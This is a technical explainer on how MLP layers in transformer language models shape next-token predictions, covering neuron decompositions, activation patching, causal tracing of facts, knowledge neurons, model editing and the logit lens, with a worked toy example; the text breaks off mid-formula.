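# Identifying interpretable functions of MLP layers in transformer language models

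## What an MLP layer computes and how it changes a prediction

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built mainly from attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which some papers call feed-forward networks (FFNs). A transformer language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. Each MLP layer computes an update and adds it to the model's internal state, making some continuations more likely and others less likely. Working out what these updates do is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

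MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues still left MLP layers out of most of that paper's analysis because they had made much less progress with MLP layers than with attention.

### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. At each position, an attention layer adds a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It takes the stream vector at that position, computes a new vector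 of the same length and adds it to the stream.

After the last layer the model rescales the stream vector at the final position (the last normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row yields a dot product with the stream: multiply matching coordinates and add up. The result is that token's logit, $z_t$. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

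$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and a token whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely.

For a sense of scale, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026 with 3.9 billion parameters. Its residual stream has 2,560 coordinates, and its vocabulary has 115,272 tokens. Each of its 36 MLP layers has 9,728 hidden units, for a total of about 350,000.

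### The MLP output as a sum over neurons

In the original transformer an MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle belong to the neurons, and the whole computation splits up neuron by neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

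Here $x$ is the stream vector after a normalisation step, $w_i$ is the neuron's input direction (the weight vector that it compares with $x$), $b_i$ is a bias, $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, $a_i$ is the activation and $v_i$ is the output direction. The formula omits a constant vector that some models add at the end, because it does not depend on the text. The classic nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, writes the MLP output in this summed form, which holds for any transformer with such layers. Some papers call $w_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, after an account of MLP layers as key-value memories.

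The output directions are the same for every text, and only the activations vary. A layer with 9,728 neurons therefore always adds some weighted sum of the same 9,728 vectors to the stream.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with a two-coordinate stream, an MLP layer of two ReLU neurons, and a vocabulary of "Paris", "Rome" and "the". It omits biases and normalisation for now. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Paris", (−1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "the". Neuron 1 has input direction (1, 1) and output direction (0.5, −0.5). Neuron 2 has input direction (−1, 1) and output direction (0.5, 0.5).

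Suppose this MLP layer is the model's last layer and the stream holds (1, 2) when it arrives there. The activations are

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 + 2) = 3, \qquad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(-1 + 2) = 1$$

and the MLP output is 3 × (0.5, −0.5) + 1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (2, −1). Adding it moves the stream from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The table follows the logits and probabilities.

| Token | Logit before | Neuron 1 adds | Neuron 2 adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
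|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 3 | 25.9% | 87.9% |
| Rome | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| the | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 70.5% | 11.9% |

The update changes the model's top prediction from "the" to "Paris". Neuron 1 causes nearly all of this change, since "Paris" still reaches a probability of 87.6% without neuron 2. Neuron 2 raises the logits of "Paris" and "the" by the same amount, so it doesn't change the odds between them. On its own, it would raise the probability of "Paris" only from 25.9% to 26.5%.

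Neuron 2 had a negligible effect on the leading candidates in the previous context, but with the same output direction it can change the top prediction in another. If the stream instead contains (−2, 1), neuron 1 computes −1, which ReLU sets to zero, and neuron 2 has an activation of 3. The MLP output is then (1.5, 1.5). Adding it to the stream lowers the probability of "Rome" from 72.1% to 11.4% and raises that of "the" from 26.5% to 84.4%.

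### Gated neurons and experts

Most current models use a variant in which each neuron has two input directions. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a family of these gated layers. In summed form only the activation changes:

$$a_i = f(g_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

The new vector $g_i$ is the gate direction. In the SwiGLU version, $f$ is the Swish function, $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ for large positive inputs, close to zero for large negative ones and slightly negative in between. The GEGLU version uses the similar GELU function. A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ungated one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. Log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. Shazeer offered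 no explanation for the improvement. Later models adopted both versions. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 as SwiGLU models and Gemma 2 as a GEGLU model.

Gating matters for interpretation mainly because it allows activations to be negative as well as positive. A ReLU neuron either adds its output direction or adds nothing. A gated neuron whose gate input is 2 and whose other input is −1.5 has an activation of about −2.6, so it subtracts its output direction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) stresses this point. It also reports neurons for which treating Swish as a smooth ReLU is misleading, because the small negative values of Swish are not always negligible. The paper notes that flipping the signs of both $w_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's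 behaviour unchanged, so which activations are called positive and which negative is arbitrary. A description of a gated neuron has to cover both signs and give the effect of each.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single MLP of a layer with many smaller ones and a router that picks a few for each token. Raschka reports that 77 of the 78 layers in Tencent's Hy4 have this form, and that each uses 8 of 256 routed experts plus one that is always on. The output is still a sum over neurons, but only over those in the chosen experts, and each expert's contribution is multiplied by a weight from the router. A neuron in an expert that the router doesn't pick adds nothing, however well the stream matches its input direction, so the router's choice is part of what triggers the neuron.

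### From one layer's output to the final logits

The toy layer was the last one. In a real model dozens of layers add to the same stream, and its final value at a position is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the vectors that each layer added in this run. The unembedding is linear, so it could act on each term separately if the last normalisation did not stand in between. In most current models this is RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The constants can move into the unembedding rows, which leaves only the division by $r$. (The older layer normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate, which is a linear operation and can move as well.) Once one fixes $r$ at the value it took in the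 run, the logit of token $t$, with unembedding row $u_t$, splits exactly:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{r}\left( u_t \cdot h_0 + \sum_\ell u_t \cdot \text{Attn}_\ell + \sum_\ell u_t \cdot \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

Each MLP term splits further by neuron, and neuron $i$ directly contributes $a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)/r$. The product $u_t \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model.

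Fixing $r$ is a real restriction, as the toy model shows once it has an RMS normalisation at the end. The final stream (3, 1) has a root mean square of 2.24, so the logit of "Paris" becomes 3/2.24 = 1.34, of which the MLP layer contributed 0.89 and the earlier stream 0.45. If we delete the MLP output and run the model again, the logit drops to 0.63 rather than 0.45, because the shorter vector (1, 2) has a root mean square of only 1.58. The split correctly describes where the logit came from in the original run, but it mispredicts the logit after a component is removed.

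Some models, such as Domyn Edge, normalise a second time by applying RMS normalisation to the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, the neuron sum needs a second fixed scale for each layer and position.

#### Later layers respond to earlier ones

Normalisation is a smaller problem than the way later layers respond to changes in the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, describes the effect of adding a vector $v$ to the stream midway through the model. This changes the input and output of every later layer, so the later terms of the sum change too. If the stream were linear in the useful sense, the final stream would shift by $v$ or by some simple function of it.

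The two contexts of the toy example show this. If an earlier layer added an extra (−3, −1), the stream would go from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). The final stream would then go from (3, 1) to (−0.5, 2.5), a shift of (−3.5, 1.5). The second coordinate rises even though the earlier layer lowered it, because neuron 1 switches off and neuron 2's activation triples.

The note also points out that any layered network, even one without residual connections, can be written as a sum of layer outputs by giving the latest layer a weight of one and all the others zero. Additivity alone therefore guarantees nothing about interventions. This seems right, and it limits the equation above to an exact accounting of a run that has already happened. The equation gives an MLP layer's direct contribution to the logits but omits any effect the layer had by changing the inputs of later layers. For the last MLP layer, with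 $r$ fixed, it omits nothing, and Elhage and colleagues remark that this makes the last layer much easier to study. For an MLP layer a third of the way through the model, the direct contribution may be a small part of the layer's total effect on the logits.

#### Streams that do more than add

The plain sum no longer describes every new model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports an architecture with several parallel residual streams. At each layer the model forms a weighted combination of the streams, runs the attention or MLP layer on that one vector, and distributes the output back over streams that it has meanwhile mixed with one another:

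$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

$X_\ell$ holds the streams, $F_\ell$ is the layer, and the model computes the mixing weights $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ partly from the input. According to Raschka, DeepSeek-V4 has four streams and merges them into one before the last normalisation. A second design, attention residuals, keeps the outputs of earlier layers separate, and each layer takes its own weighted average of them. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the equations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a version that works on blocks of layers. GLM-5.4 runs its layers 27 to 54 twice for each token, so each of those MLP layers has two outputs to explain.

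In the first two designs, fixing the mixing weights at their values for a given run, as with $r$, recovers a weighted version of the sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, froze the mixing weights in a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero and then restored one. Averaged over layers, restoring that stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage, depending on the pair, which suggests that the streams overlap considerably. They also warn that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The practical difference from single-stream models may be smaller than the equations suggest. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that signal and interpretable features gather in one dominant stream, so such models behave much like ordinary ones.

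### Why neurons, and why they often disappoint

An MLP output can be divided up in many ways besides the sum over neurons. One is to list its coordinates, of which there are 2,560 in Domyn Edge, but these are arbitrary. If we rotate every vector in the toy example by 90 degrees, including the stream, the input and output directions, and the unembedding rows, the MLP output changes from (2, −1) to (1, 2). All the dot products stay the same, and so does every activation, logit and probability. A statement such as "the first coordinate of the output encodes France" would therefore hold in only one of two equivalent versions of the model.

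Neurons do not allow this, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. In the second context, the two neurons had inputs of −1 and 3, which ReLU turns into 0 and 3. If the layer instead applied ReLU to their sum and difference, 2 and −4, it would get 2 and 0, which convert back to 1 and 1 rather than 0 and 3. The neurons therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which the MLP output lacks. Having a privileged basis means that something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with individual neurons.

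A neuron is polysemantic if it activates on several unrelated patterns, which can easily happen. In the toy stream, the vectors (−3, 0) and (0, 3) are at right angles, but both give neuron 2 an activation of 3. If the first came from legal prose and the second from closing brackets, neuron 2 would respond to both and write the same vector for each. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour in connection with each pattern.

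The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so one neuron helps represent several features. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues found most MLP neurons hard to form hypotheses about. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. But Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found the MLP's wide hidden layer more interpretable than previously thought.

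### What a claim about a function has to specify

A usable claim about the function of an MLP layer, a neuron or a group of neurons has to include what triggers it, what it writes to the stream, and how that write changes the model's output. "This neuron is about France", for example, is too vague to test. In the toy model, a stream vector with a large component along (1, 1) triggers neuron 1, which writes a multiple of (0.5, −0.5). When the stream holds (1, 2), that write raises the probability of "Paris" from 25.9% to 87.6%, mostly by lowering the probability of "the". Any claim about the change in output needs a stated context and comparison, because the effect of a fixed output direction can vary widely, as it did for neuron 2.

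Gerstner and Schütze observe that some earlier work classified neurons by the contexts that activate them and some by their output weights, with little attention to how the two relate. That relation can reverse the interpretation of a neuron. For example, a neuron that activates when the residual stream already points towards the token "review" may strengthen that direction or weaken it, and a list of the texts that activate the neuron does not show which. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons which strengthen the direction they detect dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards neurons that weaken it.

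Projecting a layer's output onto the vocabulary gives evidence about what the layer writes, and searching large amounts of text for high activations gives evidence about what triggers it. Only an intervention, such as removing the output or moving it into another prompt, shows what the output changes. Investigations usually start by intervening on whole layers, because a model with dozens of MLP layers has far too many neurons to examine one at a time.

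## Locating the layers that matter for a behaviour

To find the relevant MLP layers, a researcher first chooses a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They pair this prompt with a similar one that has a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". They then change the output of one MLP layer at a time and measure how far the prediction moves from one answer towards the other.

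The second prompt determines which layers the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several possible second prompts for "The Colosseum is in". "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and reveals the components that deal with landmarks, while the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" reveals those that track the language. A layer that does the same thing in both prompts shows no effect. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, the experiment misses a layer that raises the logits of all country names, though the model may well need that layer.

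The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the corrupted run uses the Colosseum prompt. Zhang and Nanda prefer this metric to the probability of the correct answer, because the probability can miss components that make that answer less likely. If "Paris" already has a probability near zero in the corrupted run, such a component can hardly lower it further.

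### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites a layer's output during an otherwise normal run and lets the later layers recompute. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes the layer's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation writes the output that the layer computed on another prompt. Resample ablation is also one direction of activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, because it puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising goes the other way and tests whether a clean activation restores the answer in the corrupted run. The procedure takes three runs:

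1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every MLP layer at every position.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and do the same.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one MLP output with the saved one from the other prompt, and record the logits.

The third run is then repeated for each layer and position of interest. The toy model of the previous section shows how the results can differ. Let the stream be (1, 2) in the clean context and (−2, 1) in the corrupted one, and let the metric be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "the". Mean ablation averages over these two contexts.

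| Run | MLP output | Final stream | "Paris" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Corrupted | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 2.5) | −3 |
| Clean, zero ablation | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Clean, mean ablation | (1.75, 0.25) | (2.75, 2.25) | 0.5 |
| Clean, resample ablation | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | −1 |
| Corrupted, denoising | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The gap between the "Paris" and "the" logits is 5 larger in the clean run than in the corrupted run. Resampling the layer's output lowers the gap by 3, and denoising it in the corrupted run raises the gap by 3, so the layer's output accounts for 60% of the difference between the runs and the incoming stream accounts for the rest. Mean ablation lowers the gap by only 1.5, because half of the clean output remains in the average. Zero ablation matches resampling only because the corrupted output happens to raise both logits by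 equal amounts.

#### What can mislead

Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. If a layer adds roughly the same large vector in every context and later layers depend on it, zero ablation damages almost any behaviour, so the layer looks important for the one under study. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 has a large effect on the output whatever the task, so Zhang and Nanda disregard the high scores of the first three layers in their experiments on factual recall. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, but an average over many contexts may be a vector that the layer never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a real output, although it still combines that output with the residual stream from a different prompt.

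Noising or denoising one component at a time can miss components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that needs both A and B. Noising either input breaks C, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores C, but noising only one has no effect because the other is redundant with it. Real models have a similar redundancy, in the form of backup components that become active when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

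Patching a layer can leave the output unchanged even when that layer encodes the relevant information, because the model may have backups or the layer's output may work only together with another's. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of interpretability methods for non-experts, says that such a null result means the information was encoded elsewhere, which is too strong a conclusion in these cases. Running both noising and denoising catches some of them, and patching several layers at once catches more.

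### Causal tracing of facts about a named subject

The best-known use of these methods on MLP layers concerns facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, rather than swapping the subject for another one. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations in the noisy run, a form of denoising that they call causal tracing.

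Restoring MLP outputs helped most in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (such as "le" when the model splits "Needle" into tokens). The effect peaked at 6.6 points around layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

Those figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers together. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that information accumulates across layers. So the experiment located a region that covers about a fifth of the model and accounts for roughly a third of the total effect. The position also varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window separately for each statement, the probability recovered to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best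 fixed location. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLP layers were needed. They restored the whole stream vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention outputs produced no such change. This is better evidence than the first peak because it shows that the subject's name affects the answer through something the middle MLP layers compute. From both results, they proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

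The sharpness of the peak depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of real prompts, swapping one subject for another. The peak near layer 16 was clear with noise but barely visible with swaps, and across window sizes it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. However, they don't call the noise results illusory, and swaps gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They also found that patching a window of layers together produces a more pronounced peak than patching each layer separately and summing the effects. They recommend using swaps, which is sensible for any new study.

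### Early MLP layers enrich the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject in a window of middle or upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The last position therefore collects information about the relation before information about the subject.

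They then examined what the subject's position holds by that stage. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to rank tokens, and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

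To find the source of these associations, Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. Doing this in early layers reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers therefore add many attributes of the subject before the model selects the one needed to complete the prompt, a process they call subject enrichment.

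The model narrows to an answer later, mostly in the attention layers. In 68.2% of the queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector at that point, so attention does more than copy the subject's strongest association. Feeding attention the subject's vector from an early layer, before enrichment, cut the extraction rate by up to half.

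In this account, MLP layers add information related to the subject rather than store the answer to a question. An early layer that responds to "Iron Man" may write "Marvel" and "armor" whether the prompt asks about the publisher or the suit. The evidence has two weaknesses. The logit lens is only approximate in early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The 88% figure comes from zeroing ten layers at once and counting related words, so it doesn't measure the loss of correct answers.

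### The same tests on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that the model answered correctly. GPT and Llama models mostly repeated the earlier pattern, with large effects from early MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen models, and the DeepSeek models distilled from them, also showed large effects from early attention layers. Choe and colleagues conclude that in these models early attention contributes more to recall than the MLP layers do.

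Their other tests cast doubt on that conclusion. In one, they restored the stream and then put back the corrupted output of selected layers, much as Meng and colleagues had done. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the selected MLP layers removed 83.6% of the restored effect, and corrupting the selected attention layers removed 8.3%, compared with 69.5% and 31.3% in GPT-2 XL. By this test, the Qwen model depends on its MLP layers more than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underrates attention, since information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they zeroed five consecutive layers at a time and counted related words in the model's predictions. Blocking early attention in the Qwen models substantially reduced that count.

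All three results would fit one explanation, in which early attention may gather the parts of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", at its last token, and the MLP layers may then look up the whole name. Restoring the attention output would give the MLP layers the input they need. Corrupting it would matter little once the stream had received the gathered name, and zeroing it from the start would leave the MLP layers with only part of the name. Meng and colleagues suggested something similar for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where early attention also had a visible effect. They proposed that a model with fewer layers has to gather the name within a layer or two. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect in several models with few layers. So far, early MLP layers have proved important in most of the families tested, while the role of attention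 varies from model to model.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to trace individual facts to a few neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they scored all 36,864 MLP neurons with a gradient-based attribution and kept those that scored highly across most rewordings. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its original value, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect.

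The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the selection threshold until the average lay between two and five. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to the relation "capital of" rather than to the subject, Ireland. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers of BERT, whereas causal tracing in GPT models points to the middle layers. But the two results concern different stages of the process, because Dai and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the missing word.

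*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It used sentences in which a word such as "this" or "these" has to agree with a noun, and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Zeroing it also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "multiple" and "several", and of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than implementing a rule of grammar.

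They also found that the edits rarely changed the model's choice. Switching off the selected neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the grammatical decisions. For facts, they cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for edits based on knowledge neurons, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which should not be called knowledge.

Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge", which researchers can set aside when describing a neuron. The plural neuron is a good example of a function found by this method, with a known trigger and a measured effect on a whole class of words. The low rate of reversals is more damaging to the original thesis, because a few neurons can shift a probability by 29% and still be a small part of what determines the answer. Researchers still use the approach. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers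 via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends it to models that process images, and reports that differences in activation are crucial for finding neurons tied to specific knowledge.

### Whether the located layer is the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the model. They reasoned that if the fact is in the middle MLP layers, an edit there should replace it. Their method, ROME, changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer so that the subject's name triggers a new output, which they optimise to produce a chosen false answer. The edits worked very well.

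*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the paper measured the tracing effect at each of several layers and the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13).

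The link between tracing and editing remained weak even when there was more variation to explain. In the experiment behind the first of these numbers, ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The highest figures came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

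Their explanation is that many layers could hold a given fact and some of them happen to do so. An edit at another layer can override what the usual layers contribute, so a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored where the edit was made. They still consider causal tracing informative about where a representation carries information during a run, but treat where best to edit as a separate question. Niu and colleagues accept the result but reject the broader suggestion that a better understanding of mechanisms may not help with control. They blame the restriction to MLP weights and expect edits based on whole circuits, including attention, to do better, though they do not present such an edit.

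Work from 2026 gives both sides some support. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. They found the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the phrasing, although results tended to fall in the same part of the model. They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, a token linked to South Africa first entered the logit lens's top ten at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. The edited model reached the new answer by a different route from the one it normally uses for a birthplace, as one would expect if the edit overrides a fact without replacing it. Benz and colleagues treat these as single examples. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, still presents localisation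 as the diagnostic step before any intervention. That order is reasonable as long as the researcher also tests the intervention at other layers.

### What a located layer establishes

If copying an MLP layer's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer "Paris", that output is sufficient to restore the answer in that context. If copying the corrupted output into the clean run removes the answer, the clean output is necessary in that context. Neither result implies the other, and both apply only to the kind of prompts used, so swapping landmarks doesn't show how the layer processes prompts about people or companies.

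Restoring a layer's clean output can bring back the behaviour even if the layer's own weights did not supply the information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back "Prize" while the head is still corrupted, because the saved activation already reflects what the head copied in the clean run. Similarly, the clean output of MLP layer 20 depends on everything that layers 0 to 19 did in the clean run. Layer 20 might have retrieved "Paris" from its own weights, or it might have strengthened a direction already in the residual stream. Comparing the layer's input with its output helps to distinguish these cases.

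An effect measured for one layer may also change when another layer changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. If component A comes before component B, the standard experiment uses two runs to measure B's effect with A in its normal state. They add two runs with A changed, one with B's output held at its clean value and one with it replaced, and compare the difference between these runs with the original effect. They tried this on two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small that help to decide which of two people a sentence refers to. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the standard measurement carried over well. That result covers only one connection between attention heads, and testing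 a pair of MLP layers would require all four runs on that pair.

Locating a layer that matters for a behaviour does not show what the layer writes. A layer that raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 relative to "Rome" might be promoting "Paris", suppressing "Rome", or promoting every French city and suppressing every Italian one. Recording the two logits separately distinguishes the first two cases. Recognising the third requires checking how the layer's output affects the rest of the vocabulary.

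## Reading a layer's output through the vocabulary

Multiplying an MLP output by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" score highest and "Rome" and "Milan" lowest, the layer probably favours French cities as a group over Italian ones, rather than one particular answer. This method applies the logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced for reading the residual stream.

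### The logit lens

The logit lens treats the stream after layer $\ell$, $h_\ell$, as if it were the final one. It applies the last normalisation and then the unembedding $U$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This amounts to setting the updates of all later layers to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

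nostalgebraist tried it on the 48-layer GPT-2 as the model read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses, and the later ones refined them. After "an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive". In another text, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma", but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens did not pick up.

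The architecture doesn't guarantee that the method works. A model could rotate its stream at every layer and compute exactly the same predictions, yet produce gibberish under the lens. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the stream, which makes it easy to leave the coordinates alone, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

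### What one neuron does to the probabilities

The multiplication also works on a single neuron's output direction. A year before the work on subject enrichment, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived what it means there. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the stream $h$, so the logit of token $t$ goes from $u_t \cdot h$ to $u_t \cdot h + a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$. The softmax exponentiates logits, and exponentiation turns the sum into a product:

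$$p_t \;\propto\; e^{u_t \cdot h} \times e^{a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)}$$

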